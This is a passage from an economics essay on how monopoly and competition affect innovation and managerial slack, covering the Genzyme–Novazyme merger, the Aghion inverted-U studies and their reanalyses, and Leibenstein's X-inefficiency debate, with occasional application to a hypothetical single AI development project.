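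Whinston also describes simulations by Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire of an industry where three or four firms usually compete on price and invest in better products. When all the firms and potential entrants merge, industry profits rise from 70 to 218, consumers' gains fall from 301 to 115, and innovation falls sharply. The merged firm is close to a secure monopoly, since nobody is left to enter. However, a rule limiting each firm to 65 percent of the market also makes consumers worse off, so not every restriction on large firms helps.

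Protecting the current monopolist makes it more valuable to become the next one, but it also makes entry harder. Ilya Segal and Whinston studied both effects in a model where incumbents could sign contracts that prevented customers from buying from entrants. A successful entrant could then use the same kind of contract itself. Segal and Whinston found that allowing these contracts generally reduced innovation.

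### The Genzyme and Novazyme merger

The main evidence on whether Genzyme's merger with Novazyme did any harm is what happened afterwards. Genzyme bought Novazyme in September 2001 for $137.5 million, plus up to $87.5 million more if certain conditions were met, although Novazyme had no products or revenue. Genzyme already had three treatments for Pompe disease in development. Novazyme had one, which had shown some promise in mice. Its chief executive, John Crowley, had two children with the disease.

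Under the US law on drugs for rare diseases, the first company to win approval would have seven years of exclusive sales unless someone developed a superior treatment. Genzyme and Novazyme could therefore compete first to get a treatment approved and later to develop a better one.

After the purchase, Genzyme compared all four treatments and took only the one it had developed itself into clinical trials. Those trials began in 2003, and regulators approved the treatment in 2006. Before the merger, Novazyme had expected to start its trials by the end of 2001. By 2003, the expected start had slipped to between 2009 and 2011.

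Timothy Muris, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saw no harm in the merger. He did not think the companies had been racing for the first approval. Genzyme said its treatment could reach patients soonest and that Novazyme's technology was promising mainly as the basis for a better second treatment. Muris recognised that Genzyme might delay the second treatment to protect sales of the first, but he considered this "a bare theoretical possibility". He also thought the merger had improved the Novazyme programme's chances, and that comparing the four treatments side by side was a benefit.

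Commissioner Thompson dissented, arguing that the two companies had been racing and that this had sped up their work. Shapiro also finds Muris's reasoning weak. Genzyme made its statements while the Commission was investigating it, and they don't rule out that it hurried because of Novazyme. Muris noted that Genzyme would still have some reason to develop a better treatment, but that is true of any monopolist, so the argument would excuse any merger to monopoly. Genzyme could have compared its own three treatments without buying the fourth. Novazyme didn't need Genzyme's money either, since Genentech had offered to invest $22.5 million and pay most of the future development costs.

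The delay is hard to reconcile with Muris's claim that the merger helped Novazyme's programme, and it is what we would expect from the replacement effect. But it doesn't prove that Genzyme was protecting its own treatment. Genzyme's scientists had doubted Novazyme's approach from the beginning, and they might have delayed it for that reason alone. Shapiro sees their scepticism as an argument for separate ownership, because an independent Novazyme could have kept testing an idea that Genzyme's scientists didn't believe in. The same concern applies to a single AI project, where a promising approach to alignment might get no funding if one group of managers thought it was hopeless.

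The Commission was less permissive in 2009, when Thoratec tried to buy HeartWare. Thoratec was the only company with American approval to sell a certain type of heart pump, and HeartWare was developing a competing one. The Commission challenged the purchase and said competition from HeartWare had already forced Thoratec to innovate.

### Estimates from disk drives and processors

Two studies estimate how much these effects matter in real industries. Both use structural models, in which economists specify how firms make decisions, estimate firms' costs and customers' preferences from data, and calculate what would have happened under different conditions.

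Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) studies why established makers of hard disk drives were slower than new firms to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Its model separates three possible influences: lost sales of the older drives, the wish to get ahead of rivals, and differences in the cost of innovating. Igami found that established firms had strong reasons to preempt rivals and could innovate more cheaply than entrants, but their reluctance to replace their own products explained at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between the two groups. The replacement effect can evidently outweigh preemption even when an incumbent faces real threats.

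Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon reached a different result for computer processors in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011). They modelled Intel, its smaller rival AMD, and customers who decide when to upgrade, expecting better and cheaper processors to come. When they removed AMD from the model, product quality improved 4.2 percent faster, but higher prices cost consumers about $12 billion a year.

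The explanation is that processors last a long time. Suppose that everybody who wants a processor already has one and that processors never wear out. If the monopolist stops improving them, it will soon sell almost nothing. Its profit without innovating is then close to zero, so the replacement effect is weak because a new processor would displace little existing profit. In effect, the monopolist competes with the processors it has already sold. A rival can weaken the monopolist's incentive to innovate by taking some of the upgrade sales and pushing down the price of the rest.

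An uncontested AI project would face this pressure only if its customers could keep using what they had already bought. Somebody who owns a processor can put off replacing it for years, but a customer who pays to use a model on the developer's servers loses access when the payments stop. The developer can therefore keep earning money from an old model without improving it. If the project had let customers download its models and run them on their own computers, it would have to compete with those older models.

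## How innovation varies between monopoly and intense competition

Arrow compared a monopoly with a perfectly competitive industry, but most markets lie between the two. As competition becomes more intense, innovation could keep rising, keep falling or change direction. In 1967, Frederic Scherer found that innovation among the 500 largest American companies first rose with competition and then fell. Most researchers after him went back to fitting straight lines to their data, which cannot show a turning point.

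Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005) looked again for an inverted U in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*. They found that British companies patented most at an intermediate level of competition, and they built a model to explain why. The result became one of the best known in the field.

### Level firms, leaders and laggards

In the model, the economy consists of industries with two firms each. Suppose customers spend 100 a year on an industry's product and each innovation halves the innovator's unit cost. The firms are either level, with the same unit cost, or one step apart.

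A leader one step ahead can charge just under the laggard's unit cost and make every sale. Its own costs are half its price, so on sales of 100 it earns 50, and the laggard earns nothing. Two level firms also earn nothing if they undercut each other, but they earn 25 each if they collude perfectly. The model defines an industry as more competitive when level firms collude less, and in the model firms never collude when one of them is ahead.

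Each firm chooses an innovation rate, which is the average number of innovations it would make in a year. The cost of research rises with the square of this rate, so doubling the rate from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the cost from 8 to 32 a year. A laggard can also copy the leader, which lets it catch up at a rate of *h* a year even without doing research.

A firm increases its research until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. If firms value future profits as much as present ones, their rates are:

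level firm's rate = √(*h*² + 2 × extra profit from taking the lead) − *h*

laggard's rate = √(*h*² + (level firm's rate)² + 2 × leader's profit) − *h* − level firm's rate

Both equations express profit as a share of industry sales, so the leader's profit is 0.5. The extra profit from taking the lead is 0.25 if level firms collude perfectly and 0.5 if they don't collude at all.

The first equation shows the escape-competition effect. When collusion breaks down, a level firm's profit falls from 25 to zero, but a leader still earns 50. Pulling ahead then raises a firm's profit by 50 a year instead of 25, so level firms do more research to escape competition with each other. This is Arrow's replacement effect in reverse, since a firm that earns less today has less profit to replace.

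The second equation contains the Schumpeterian effect, in which laggards do less research when competition is stronger. A laggard that catches up becomes a level firm, and competition lowers level firms' profits. Competition also makes level firms do research faster, so a laggard that catches up will probably soon fall behind again.

The leader does no research because Aghion and colleagues assume that no firm can get more than one step ahead. If the leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the technology the leader has just abandoned, so the gap is still one step. The leader's profit depends only on the gap, so it would pay for the research and gain nothing.

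This leader is the closest thing in the model to an uncontested AI project, but its idleness is a poor guide to what such a project would do. Without the automatic copying, a second step would cut the leader's unit cost to a quarter of the laggard's and raise its profit from 50 to 75. A project that couldn't be caught might extend its lead in the same way. The model limits the lead to one step so that its equations can be solved exactly. Aghion worked on a version without the limit in 2001, but it had no exact solution.

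### Why the total rises and then falls

Industries in the model go round in a cycle. Two level firms do research until one pulls ahead, and then the laggard does research until it catches up. Each cycle therefore contains two innovations, and the industry's innovation rate depends on how long the cycle takes. If *h* is 0.3, the equations give these averages:

| | Perfect collusion | Partial collusion | No collusion |
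|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit of each level firm | 25 | 13.75 | 0 |
| Months until one firm pulls ahead | 12.8 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| Months until the laggard catches up | 17.7 | 19.9 | 22.3 |
| Innovations per decade | 7.85 | 8.04 | 7.90 |

More competition shortens the level phase and lengthens the phase with one firm ahead. From the first column to the second, the level phase shortens by almost three months and the other phase lengthens by only about two, so innovation rises. From the second column to the third, the level phase shortens by about two months and the other lengthens by almost two and a half, so innovation falls.

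The turning point arises because competition changes the mix of industries. At any moment, some industries are level and others have a leader. As competition increases, level industries become rarer, because firms in them pull ahead quickly while laggards in other industries are slow to catch up. The escape-competition effect then applies to fewer industries and the Schumpeterian effect to more.

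An inverted U is only one possible outcome. If *h* were 0.1, laggards would catch up so slowly that more competition would always reduce innovation, while if *h* were 0.5, more competition would always increase it. The curve is also shallow, since its ends in the table are about 2 percent below its peak. Under these equations, neither end of an inverted U can be more than about 9 percent below the peak, whatever the values of *h* and the leader's profit.

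Small changes to the assumptions can remove the turning point. In his thesis, Correa (2011) gives a firm that has just innovated a better chance of innovating again. Laggards then have more reason to catch up, because the success that brings them level also helps them to take the lead. They catch up so quickly that firms in an industry are level most of the time, and innovation rises with competition across the whole range. Frontier AI developers probably benefit from their past successes in a similar way, so the original model's assumption that firms don't is hard to apply to them.

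Other mechanisms can also produce an inverted U, so finding one in the data would not prove that firms were innovating to escape competition. In Bonfatti, Bryce Campodonico and Pisano (2018), the cause is credit. When competition is weak and innovation very profitable, untalented people imitate talented innovators to borrow money, and lenders respond by limiting what the talented ones can borrow. More competition discourages the imitators, which lets talented innovators invest more, until falling profits discourage them too.

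### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested their model on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, which they grouped into 17 broad industries and followed from 1973 to 1994. They included every suitable company whose name began with A to L, plus all companies that did a lot of research. For each industry and year, they calculated the average number of US patents its companies took out, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited more often. This produced 354 observations.

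Their measure of competition is 1 minus the industry's average Lerner index. They couldn't observe marginal cost, so they calculated the index as operating profit, minus an estimated cost of capital, divided by sales. They preferred this to measures of concentration because many British companies sold internationally, so a company's share of the British market was a poor measure of the competition it faced.

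In the authors' preferred version, where *c* is the measure of competition, the fitted curve is:

log of expected patents = 387.46*c* − 204.55*c*² + industry effect + year effect

The industry effect removes permanent differences between industries, such as a habit of patenting everything, so the curve depends on changes within each industry over time. The curve peaks at a *c* of about 0.947, an average profit margin of just over 5 percent. The peak is close to the median *c* of 0.95, so the sample includes many observations on both sides of it.

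Causation could run in either direction here, because a successful innovation can raise an industry's profit margin and make it look less competitive. Aghion and colleagues therefore also used changes in competition caused by government policy. Margaret Thatcher's government privatised steel and telecommunications companies in the 1980s, the European single market removed trade barriers, and the British competition authority intervened in industries such as brewing and car parts. These policies affected different industries at different times, and Aghion and colleagues thought the policies had little to do with how innovative the industries were. The curve hardly changed when they used the policies to correct for innovation's effect on profit margins.

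They also confirmed two other predictions. First, the productivity gap between the best firm and the rest was wider in more competitive industries, as expected if competition pushes firms to innovate to get ahead of their rivals and then discourages laggards from catching up. Second, the curve was steeper in industries where firms were closer in productivity. A separate test using research spending instead of patents produced the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

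The size of the estimated effect is harder to reconcile with the model. On the fitted curve, expected patents for a given industry and year are 70 percent below the peak at the lowest level of competition in the sample, and 31 percent below it at the highest. The simple model allows a difference of at most 9 percent. Patents needn't rise in proportion to innovation, but something other than the model's two effects probably explains much of the curve.

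### Reanalyses of the same data

Correa reanalysed the original British data and questioned whether the policy changes affected innovation only through competition. Governments often privatise companies to make them more efficient, so privatisation may also affect innovation directly. The original study used 36 variables to isolate outside changes in competition, including the policy changes and figures from American and French industries. Correa rejected the assumption that all 36 were unrelated to other influences on innovation. When he kept only the nine that seemed least likely to be related to those influences, innovation fell as competition increased, and the inverted U disappeared.

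He also found that the relationship changed in the early 1980s. When he used all 36 variables, more competition was associated with more innovation before 1981, but there was no clear relationship afterwards. The United States created a specialised court for patent appeals in 1982, and companies then applied for many more patents, so a patent may not have represented the same amount of innovation throughout the period. Correa warned that his own results should be treated cautiously too, because none of his sets of variables predicted competition very well.

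After the Nobel prize brought new attention to the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman criticised it in an October 2025 blog post, *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners*. He pointed out that the raw data look more like a curve that rises and then flattens than one that rises and then falls. The authors had fitted a quadratic, which can bend downwards even when the data don't. A reader of the post illustrated this by fitting a quadratic to the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100. The logarithms rise throughout, but the fitted curve starts to fall at about 82.

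Gelman then reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship"*, which he submitted to a journal in December 2025. He replaced the quadratic with two nearly straight lines joined by a bend, which could show either a levelling off or a decline. He still found an inverted U, and his model gave a probability of over 99 percent that innovation first rises with competition and then falls.

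But the result held only because he assumed, as the original paper did, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also left two of his earlier concerns unresolved: whether patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition, and whether competition takes time to affect patenting. His reanalysis largely answers the objection to the quadratic, but it doesn't show that an average curve for British furniture, steel and computers would apply to any one of them.

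### Tests in other countries and settings

Studies of American data have found nearly every possible relationship between competition and innovation. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition among listed manufacturing companies. A stronger dollar makes imports cheaper, so American manufacturers face more competition for reasons that have little to do with their own research. Hashmi found that patents declined mildly as competition increased.

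*Competition & Innovation* (Correa and Ornaghi, 2014) found the opposite in more than two decades of data on American manufacturing. Patents and productivity both grew faster in more competitive industries, and the result held in tests that allowed for a curved relationship and used other measures of market power. *Are Markups Too High?* (Cavenaile, Celik and Tian, 2023) found an inverted U across American industries. It also found one within industries, where companies with intermediate sales relative to their rivals innovated more than the smallest or the largest.

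Hashmi suggested that British industries might contain more closely matched firms than American ones. He extended the model to allow larger gaps between firms, and found that competition could then increase innovation, reduce it or produce an inverted U, depending on how close the firms were. But he accepted that differences between the two datasets could equally explain why the British and American results disagreed.

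*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews these and other tests. It lists studies that support the curve in France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and others that question it in Sweden and Japan. A Spanish study found that competition generally increased innovation, and suggested that laggards may innovate to avoid bankruptcy. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that the average effect of competition is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the original paper, so the second conclusion is more persuasive than the first.

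Experiments can test the model's two effects more directly. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Stefan Bechtold, Lea Cassar and Holger Herz had participants play the part of firms in a laboratory and varied how much level firms earned. When level firms earned less, they invested more in research, while firms that had fallen behind invested less, especially if the game was due to end soon. These results support the model's account of incentives, but they can't show how large either effect is in a real industry, because the experimenters chose the payoffs.

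*Competition and Innovation Revisited* (Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, 2025) studies drug development without averaging over whole companies and industries. It examines how companies responded when American regulators designated a rival's drug as a breakthrough therapy, which put that rival ahead of others working on the same kind of treatment. The response generally followed an inverted U, and was strongest in markets that had been moderately competitive beforehand. This is good evidence about companies that are behind a rival, but the study can't include a company with no rivals.

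### Chinese imports in Europe and America

China's exports grew enormously after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Western manufacturers faced a large and fairly sudden increase in competition. Studies of the effect on patents found opposite results in Europe and the United States.

Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016) studied companies in 12 European countries. As Griffith and Van Reenen describe the results, companies more exposed to Chinese imports cut jobs but took out more patents, adopted more information technology and became more productive. The same was true when Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen focused on the removal of import quotas on textiles and clothing, which increased competition much more in some industries than in others.

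Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched American patents to the companies that owned them. A rise in Chinese imports might reflect growing American demand, so they predicted the rise from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. Between 1991 and 2007, each extra percentage point of the market taken by Chinese imports reduced patents by roughly 1.1 to 1.4 percent. Companies' research spending fell by about 1 percent.

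The raw figures do not show this decline. Computer makers faced far more Chinese competition than chemical companies and increased their patenting much faster, but their patenting was already growing faster before the imports arrived. Autor and colleagues found the negative effect once they allowed for the two industries' existing trends. They found no similar decline in patents from universities and governments, which suggests that the companies' decline was not simply due to a shortage of new ideas in the affected fields.

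Different methods don't seem to explain the disagreement. Autor and colleagues used the quota method on American textile and clothing companies and again found a negative effect. The estimate was imprecise, though, and those industries held less than 5 percent of manufacturing patents. In 2021, Bloom and three co-authors applied the American method to European companies and still found a positive effect.

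Both groups suggest that the inverted U could explain the difference. European markets were more fragmented and regulated in the 1990s, so extra competition may have moved them up the left side of the curve, while American markets were already competitive enough to be on the right. Autor and colleagues also note that gaps between leading and lagging firms are wider in America, which would give the Schumpeterian effect more weight. In support, they find that patents fell more among companies that were initially less profitable or used less capital, though only the difference by capital was statistically significant.

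This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. An inverted U is consistent with innovation either rising or falling as competition increases, unless somebody measures beforehand which side of the peak a market is on. In the American case, companies' patents fell roughly in proportion to their sales, employment and capital, so a simpler explanation for much of the decline may be that companies shrank, rather than that they had less incentive to innovate at a given size.

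### What the curve can tell us about monopoly

The left end of the theoretical curve represents two equally advanced firms that collude perfectly on price but still compete in research, where either can double its profit by pulling ahead. It does not represent a secure monopolist, which has no such rival. An uncontested AI project differs more from these colluding firms than they do from ordinary competitors.

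The British data don't include anything close to a pure monopoly either. The highest average Lerner index in the sample is 0.13, for makers of office and computing machinery in 1973, while the monopolist in the invented market of the earlier sections has an index of 0.25. The fitted curve is a quadratic, and it is unreliable that far beyond the data. It implies that such a firm would produce about one patent for every 2,800 that it would produce at the peak, which is hard to believe of any real monopolist, and certainly of the aluminium monopoly that Schumpeter admired.

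Individual monopolists could still be hidden in the sample, because each observation averages the companies in a broad industry. Profit margins would not reliably identify them. The invented monopolist earns 400 on sales of 1,600, but if its managers wasted 320 on an overstaffed head office, its reported margin would be 5 percent. By the study's measure, it would then have almost exactly the amount of competition that is best for innovation. The study's 2002 working paper considered pressure on managers and reported that companies with heavier debts might innovate more, especially where competition was weak, but the published version dropped this prediction.

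Better evidence about monopoly comes from estimates for particular industries. Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake (2020) studied the hard disk industry between 1996 and 2016, when mergers reduced it to three companies. Griffith and Van Reenen report that in Igami and Uetake's simulations, innovation rises when a second company joins a monopolist and again when a third joins, but shows no clear pattern after that. Goettler and Gordon studied Intel and AMD and estimated that innovation would be higher under monopoly, but their result depends on how long processors last.

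Studies of actual changes in market power also give mixed results. Martin Watzinger and co-authors (2020) found that innovation increased substantially after the American government broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly. Hyo Kang (2020) studied prosecuted American cartels and found more innovation while they were operating than after the authorities stopped them. Kang attributes this, as Schumpeter might have done, to the cartels' extra profits, which paid for research that their members could not otherwise afford.

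These studies mostly measure innovation across a whole industry, which can rise even if the original monopolist does less. When new carmakers enter the market, for example, established ones innovate less but the industry innovates more. Removing every rival from AI development could therefore reduce total research even if the remaining project worked as hard as before, because the rivals' projects would be gone. The loss would be smaller if the remaining project hired the rivals' researchers and continued their work.

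A single project could also organise competition among its contractors. The US Navy runs research contests in which companies propose solutions, then build prototypes, then compete for a production contract. Vivek Bhattacharya (2021) estimated that allowing more companies into the prototype stage would produce better innovations and benefit society as a whole. He argues that the Navy admits fewer because it cares more about keeping its own costs down. The governments behind an AI project would face the same choice, and without an outside rival for comparison, they might struggle to tell how much innovation they had given up.

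## Why managers without rivals may let effort and costs slide

The models of innovation mostly assume that a firm pursues profit as hard as it can. Hicks (1935) doubted that monopolists do, in a brief remark in *The Theory of Monopoly*, a survey of how monopolists set prices. He suspected that people who run monopolies often find each extra bit of effort much more unpleasant than the last. If so, the main benefit of their position is that they can have a quiet life instead of trying to get very close to the maximum profit.

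In the invented market, a monopolist loses little by setting its price slightly wrong. Any price between 75 and 85 earns it at least 375 of the possible 400. A price that is 5 too high loses it 25, while a unit cost that is 5 too high loses it about 94. An owner who runs the firm personally would need to value ease quite highly to let costs slide that far, but a salaried manager would not, because somebody else bears the loss.

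### A monopolist whose costs drift

Suppose the managers stop bargaining with suppliers and keep departments that nobody needs, and the unit cost rises from 60 to 66. The monopolist's best price is now 83. It sells 17 units at a margin of 17 and earns 289 instead of 400. The owners have lost more than a quarter of their profit, but the firm is still very profitable and could go on like this for decades.

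The same firm could not survive against rivals that have unit costs of 60 and undercut each other. They would push the price down to 60, so the firm would lose 6 on every unit if it matched that price and sell nothing if it charged 66. This pressure depends on some rival keeping its own costs down. If every firm's costs drifted up to 66, the price would rise to 66 and they would all survive, at least until one noticed how much it could gain by cutting costs.

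Slack also harms the monopolist's customers. They lose 55.5 from the higher price and the owners lose 111, for a total loss of 166.5 before subtracting whatever the managers gain from an easier life. The monopoly price alone, with costs at 60, causes a loss of 200. So a 10 percent rise in costs does nearly as much damage as the monopoly pricing economists usually worry about, even though this monopolist charges a third more than its costs.

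### Leibenstein's evidence

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that real economies often lose more from slack than from allocative inefficiency, which occurs when wrong prices lead people to make too much of some goods and too little of others. He started with estimates of the allocative loss. Arnold Harberger had estimated that monopoly cost the United States 0.07 percent of national product in 1929, and David Schwartzman's estimate for 1954 was 0.01 percent. Most estimates of the loss from tariffs were also well below 1 percent.

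Leibenstein showed with a rough calculation why these figures are so small:

loss = ½ × price increase × fall in sales × share of the economy affected

Suppose monopolies produce half of everything and charge 20 percent too much, and sales fall by 1.5 percent for every 1 percent rise in price. Sales then fall by 30 percent, and the loss is ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 percent of national output. Leibenstein called these figures enormous and thought monopoly prices were really only about 8 percent too high. At 8 percent, the loss is 0.24 percent. The loss shrinks so quickly because a smaller price increase also reduces sales by less.

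A firm pays excess costs on every unit it makes, so even a small excess can add up. If monopolies made up a third of the economy and their costs were 0.3 percent too high, the loss would be 0.1 percent of output, which is more than Harberger's estimate. Leibenstein found it easy to imagine managers cutting costs by more than 0.3 percent if they had to.

He then collected cases where firms had improved by much more than that. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years one had almost twice the labour productivity of the other. When new managers took over the worse refinery, it began to improve greatly with the same workers. At factories in Asia and Israel, advisers from the International Labour Organization rearranged workshops, reduced waste and changed working methods. They bought little equipment but often cut labour costs per unit by more than 25 percent.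 In a British study of 600 consulting jobs, firms earned an average return of about 200 percent on the consultants' fees.

Some of these firms may simply have learned something new, but Leibenstein thought motivation was a large part of the explanation, because some managers knew about the new methods and didn't use them. When the advisers returned after a year or more, managers at some factories in India and Pakistan had gone back to the old methods. Others had kept the new methods in one part of the factory and never tried them in the rest.

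Leibenstein admitted that his cases might be unusual and that some involved extra equipment or luck. His comparison of the two kinds of loss is also uneven, because the small figures are shares of a whole economy, while many of the large ones are savings on a single operation, such as assembling chairs. If labour is a third of a firm's costs, a 30 percent saving on labour reduces its total costs by only 10 percent, though that is still far more than 0.3 percent. He later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that X-inefficiency was sometimes 30 times as large as allocative inefficiency.

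More seriously, very little of this evidence concerns monopoly. Leibenstein showed that many firms could cut their costs, but he didn't show that firms without rivals could cut them by more. He came closest when he cited Richard Cyert and James March, who had described firms that let their unit costs rise when profits were high.

Economists have since looked for the link in banking, where some local markets are much more concentrated than others. Berger and Hannan, in *The Efficiency Cost of Market Power in the Banking Industry*, argue that the loss from a quiet life may be much larger than the loss from high prices. But Maudos and Fernández de Guevara, in *The cost of market power in banking*, found that banks with more market power controlled their costs better in 15 European countries between 1993 and 2002. That result doesn't rule out a quiet life, because well-run banks may gain market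 power by taking customers from badly run ones. Events that suddenly changed the pressure on managers, such as new takeover laws or cheaper imports, provide a better test.

### Why the same inputs can produce different outputs

Leibenstein thought that a firm's output can't be predicted just from the labour and machinery it buys, although economists usually assumed it could. His main reason was that employment contracts leave so much out. A contract can require a manager to be at work for 40 hours a week, but it can't spell out how hard the manager should look for a cheaper supplier. Firms also don't know exactly what they could produce with what they have, and they can't always buy good management even if they're willing to pay for it.

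How much people do beyond the contract then depends on their motivation. Leibenstein argued that where competitive pressure is light, many people will give up some output to feel less pressed and to get on better with their colleagues. They will also leave useful ideas undeveloped, which an owner cannot see in the way he can see an idle machine. For example, someone may vaguely sense that there is a better way to run the warehouse but work out the details only when the firm is in trouble.

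According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), Leibenstein chose the letter X because no existing term, such as organisational or motivational inefficiency, covered everything he had in mind.

He also described how costs might settle above their minimum in an industry with many firms. Each firm looks at the industry's average cost in the previous period and tries harder if its competitors' costs have fallen. Suppose the average unit cost each year is 32 plus half of last year's average. If it starts at 80, it falls to 72, then 68, then 66, and eventually settles at 64. At that point every firm is doing about as well as the others, so none feels much pressure to cut costs, even if they could all reach 60.

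Leibenstein therefore didn't think competition guaranteed low costs. This part of his theory doesn't explain why a monopolist would do worse. He based that conclusion on his more informal argument about pressure.

### Stigler's objection

Leibenstein attacked the assumption that firms minimise their costs, and Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, describes the response as a firestorm of criticism led by George Stigler. Stigler (1976), in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency*, objected that Leibenstein counted only some of the things people want. A farmer could grow more corn by working until midnight, but he also wants rest and good health. If somebody persuades him to work longer, he will have more corn and less rest, but he won't have become more efficient. Similarly, the output that seems to be missing from a relaxed factory may have been given up for leisure, or for some other good that somebody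 chose. Stigler attributed the rest to ignorance and mistakes, which he didn't think called for a new theory.

The objection works well for a monopolist who owns and runs the firm. If she lets her unit cost rise to 66, she gives up 111 of her own money, so the easier life must be worth at least 111 to her. Only her customers are worse off, by 55.5.

It works less well for hired managers, who give up none of the 111. They might take the easier life even if it was worth only 30 to them. The owners could then offer them 70 to keep costs at 60, which would leave the managers 40 and the owners 41 better off. If they don't make this bargain, both sides miss a gain. Stigler's defenders could reply that the owners can't tell whether costs are as low as possible, and that finding out might cost more than 41. The slack would then be part of the price of employing managers, like their salaries.

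Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, replied that Stigler was ultimately making unscientific appeals to abandon an idea he disliked. Leibenstein's theory, as he had developed it by then, also offered a more substantial answer. Stigler's farmer makes one decision about the whole farm, whereas a large firm's costs result from many people's separate decisions about their own effort. Two departments may each put off a tedious reorganisation because the other hasn't started, leaving the firm with high costs that nobody wanted.

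Stigler's position is also very hard to test. If anything people do instead of producing counts as a good they chose, a factory could be badly run only by mistake. But the dispute matters more for judging a monopolist than for predicting what it will do, because its customers will pay 83 instead of 80 whether the extra cost is waste or leisure.

### Targets and falling prices

From the 1980s, economists tried to explain slack while still assuming that people pursue their own interests. In their models, managers dislike effort and owners can't see how hard they work. Although these models accept much of what Stigler wanted, managers in them still often slack off. It is much less clear whether competition reduces this slack.

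Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, starts from the fact that firms in the same industry often have good and bad luck together. A fall in the price of steel, for example, lowers the costs of every carmaker. Some firms in the model maximise profit, while others have managers who would rather put in less effort.

Suppose the monopolist's managers can get the unit cost down to 60 in a bad year and 50 in a good year. The owners see only the profit, so they ask for 400, the most the managers can deliver in a bad year. In a good year, the managers could earn 625, but they let the unit cost rise to 60 and deliver only 400.

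Suppose a slack manager instead runs a small firm in a competitive industry. The firm sells 10 units, and its owners expect a profit of 50. In a bad year, the price is 65 and the unit cost is 60, so the manager just meets the target. In a good year, the manager could again reach a unit cost of 50. If the price stayed at 65, a unit cost of 60 would still meet the target, leaving slack of 10 per unit. But the profit-maximising firms also have lower costs in a good year, so they expand, and the price falls to, say, 57. The manager then needs a unit cost of 52 to meet the target, which leaves slack of only 2 per unit.

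Hart concludes that competition leads to less slack on average than a single monopolist that doesn't maximise profit. The result holds only if costs fall across the industry. If only the slack manager's costs fall, the price doesn't change and the manager can relax. Some rivals must also maximise profit, because an industry of slack firms would not expand enough to push the price down.

The owners in this story never look at a rival's costs, because the lower price puts pressure on the manager without their help. But rivals could also help them judge the manager directly. If the monopolist's unit cost rose to 66, the owners could not tell from its profit alone whether raw materials had become more expensive or the manager had let costs slide. If a rival bought the same materials and still had a unit cost of 60, they would know that the manager had let costs slide.

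Competition can also make it harder to work out from a firm's results what its manager did, as *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance* (Golan, Parlour and Rajan, 2015) shows in a model. Owners then have to pay more to get the same effort, and slack may increase. The paper also shows that a firm can become more valuable while its managers become slacker, so a study of share prices could miss the change entirely.

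Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, found a different weakness in Hart's argument. Hart assumed that managers want enough pay to live on and don't care about earning more, so a bonus has no effect on them. Scharfstein assumed instead that managers always value extra money, and showed that competition can then increase slack.

This assumption matters because if the monopolist's managers care about money, the owners can offer them a share of the extra 225 that the firm could earn in a good year. Such a bonus would remove some of the slack that competition would have removed. In a competitive market, falling prices may also reduce the profits from which a firm would pay the bonus. Most managers care about money, so Hart's result is probably a poor guide to a firm that offers large bonuses. It may better fit an organisation with fixed salaries, which a government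 project could easily be. Scharfstein concluded that economists did not yet understand exactly how competition affects incentives.

### Fear of closure and thinner profits

Competition can also put the firm out of business, and managers usually want to keep their jobs. Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, modeled this threat. More competition makes a badly run firm more likely to close, which always pushes managers to work harder. But it also reduces profits, which may make it less worthwhile for owners to pay for effort.

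The invented market can show both effects. Suppose each firm chooses how many units to make, as in the earlier example of an incumbent and an entrant, and pays 20 a year to stay open. The table shows what one firm's owners earn if its managers keep its unit cost at 60 and if they let it drift to 66, when all its rivals have unit costs of 60.

| Number of firms | Profit with a unit cost of 60 | Profit with a unit cost of 66 | Most the owners would pay to prevent slack |
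|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 269 | 111 |
| 2 | 158 | 67 | 91 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 44 | Firm closes | 44 |
| 5 | 24 | Firm closes | 24 |
| 6 | 13 | Firm closes | 13 |

A monopolist's owners gain more from good management than the owners of firms with rivals do, though the idea that monopolists enjoy a quiet life tends to obscure this. But the monopolist's managers also risk the least by managing badly. In a market with four or more firms, managers would lose their jobs if they let effort slide, but as the number of firms grows, there is less money to reward them for keeping it up.

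Suppose that managers need a bonus of 120 to keep costs down when their jobs are safe, but only 20 when slack would close the firm. With one to three firms, jobs are safe and 120 is more than the effort is worth to the owners, so they don't pay it and costs rise. With four or five firms, slack would close the firm, so the owners pay 20 and costs stay at 60. With six, even 20 is more than the effort is worth. Schmidt gives an example with the same pattern, in which effort rises as the first rivals join a monopolist and eventually falls when competition becomes too intense.

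Small changes to these numbers can reverse the first part of the pattern. If managers with safe jobs needed a bonus of only 100, the monopolist's owners would pay it. They would stop when the first rival arrived, because the effort would then be worth only 91 to them, so competition would make the managers slacker. Schmidt identifies natural conditions under which more competition always reduces slack, but in general it may not. The effect depends on how much managers fear closure and how quickly competition reduces the value of their effort to the owners.

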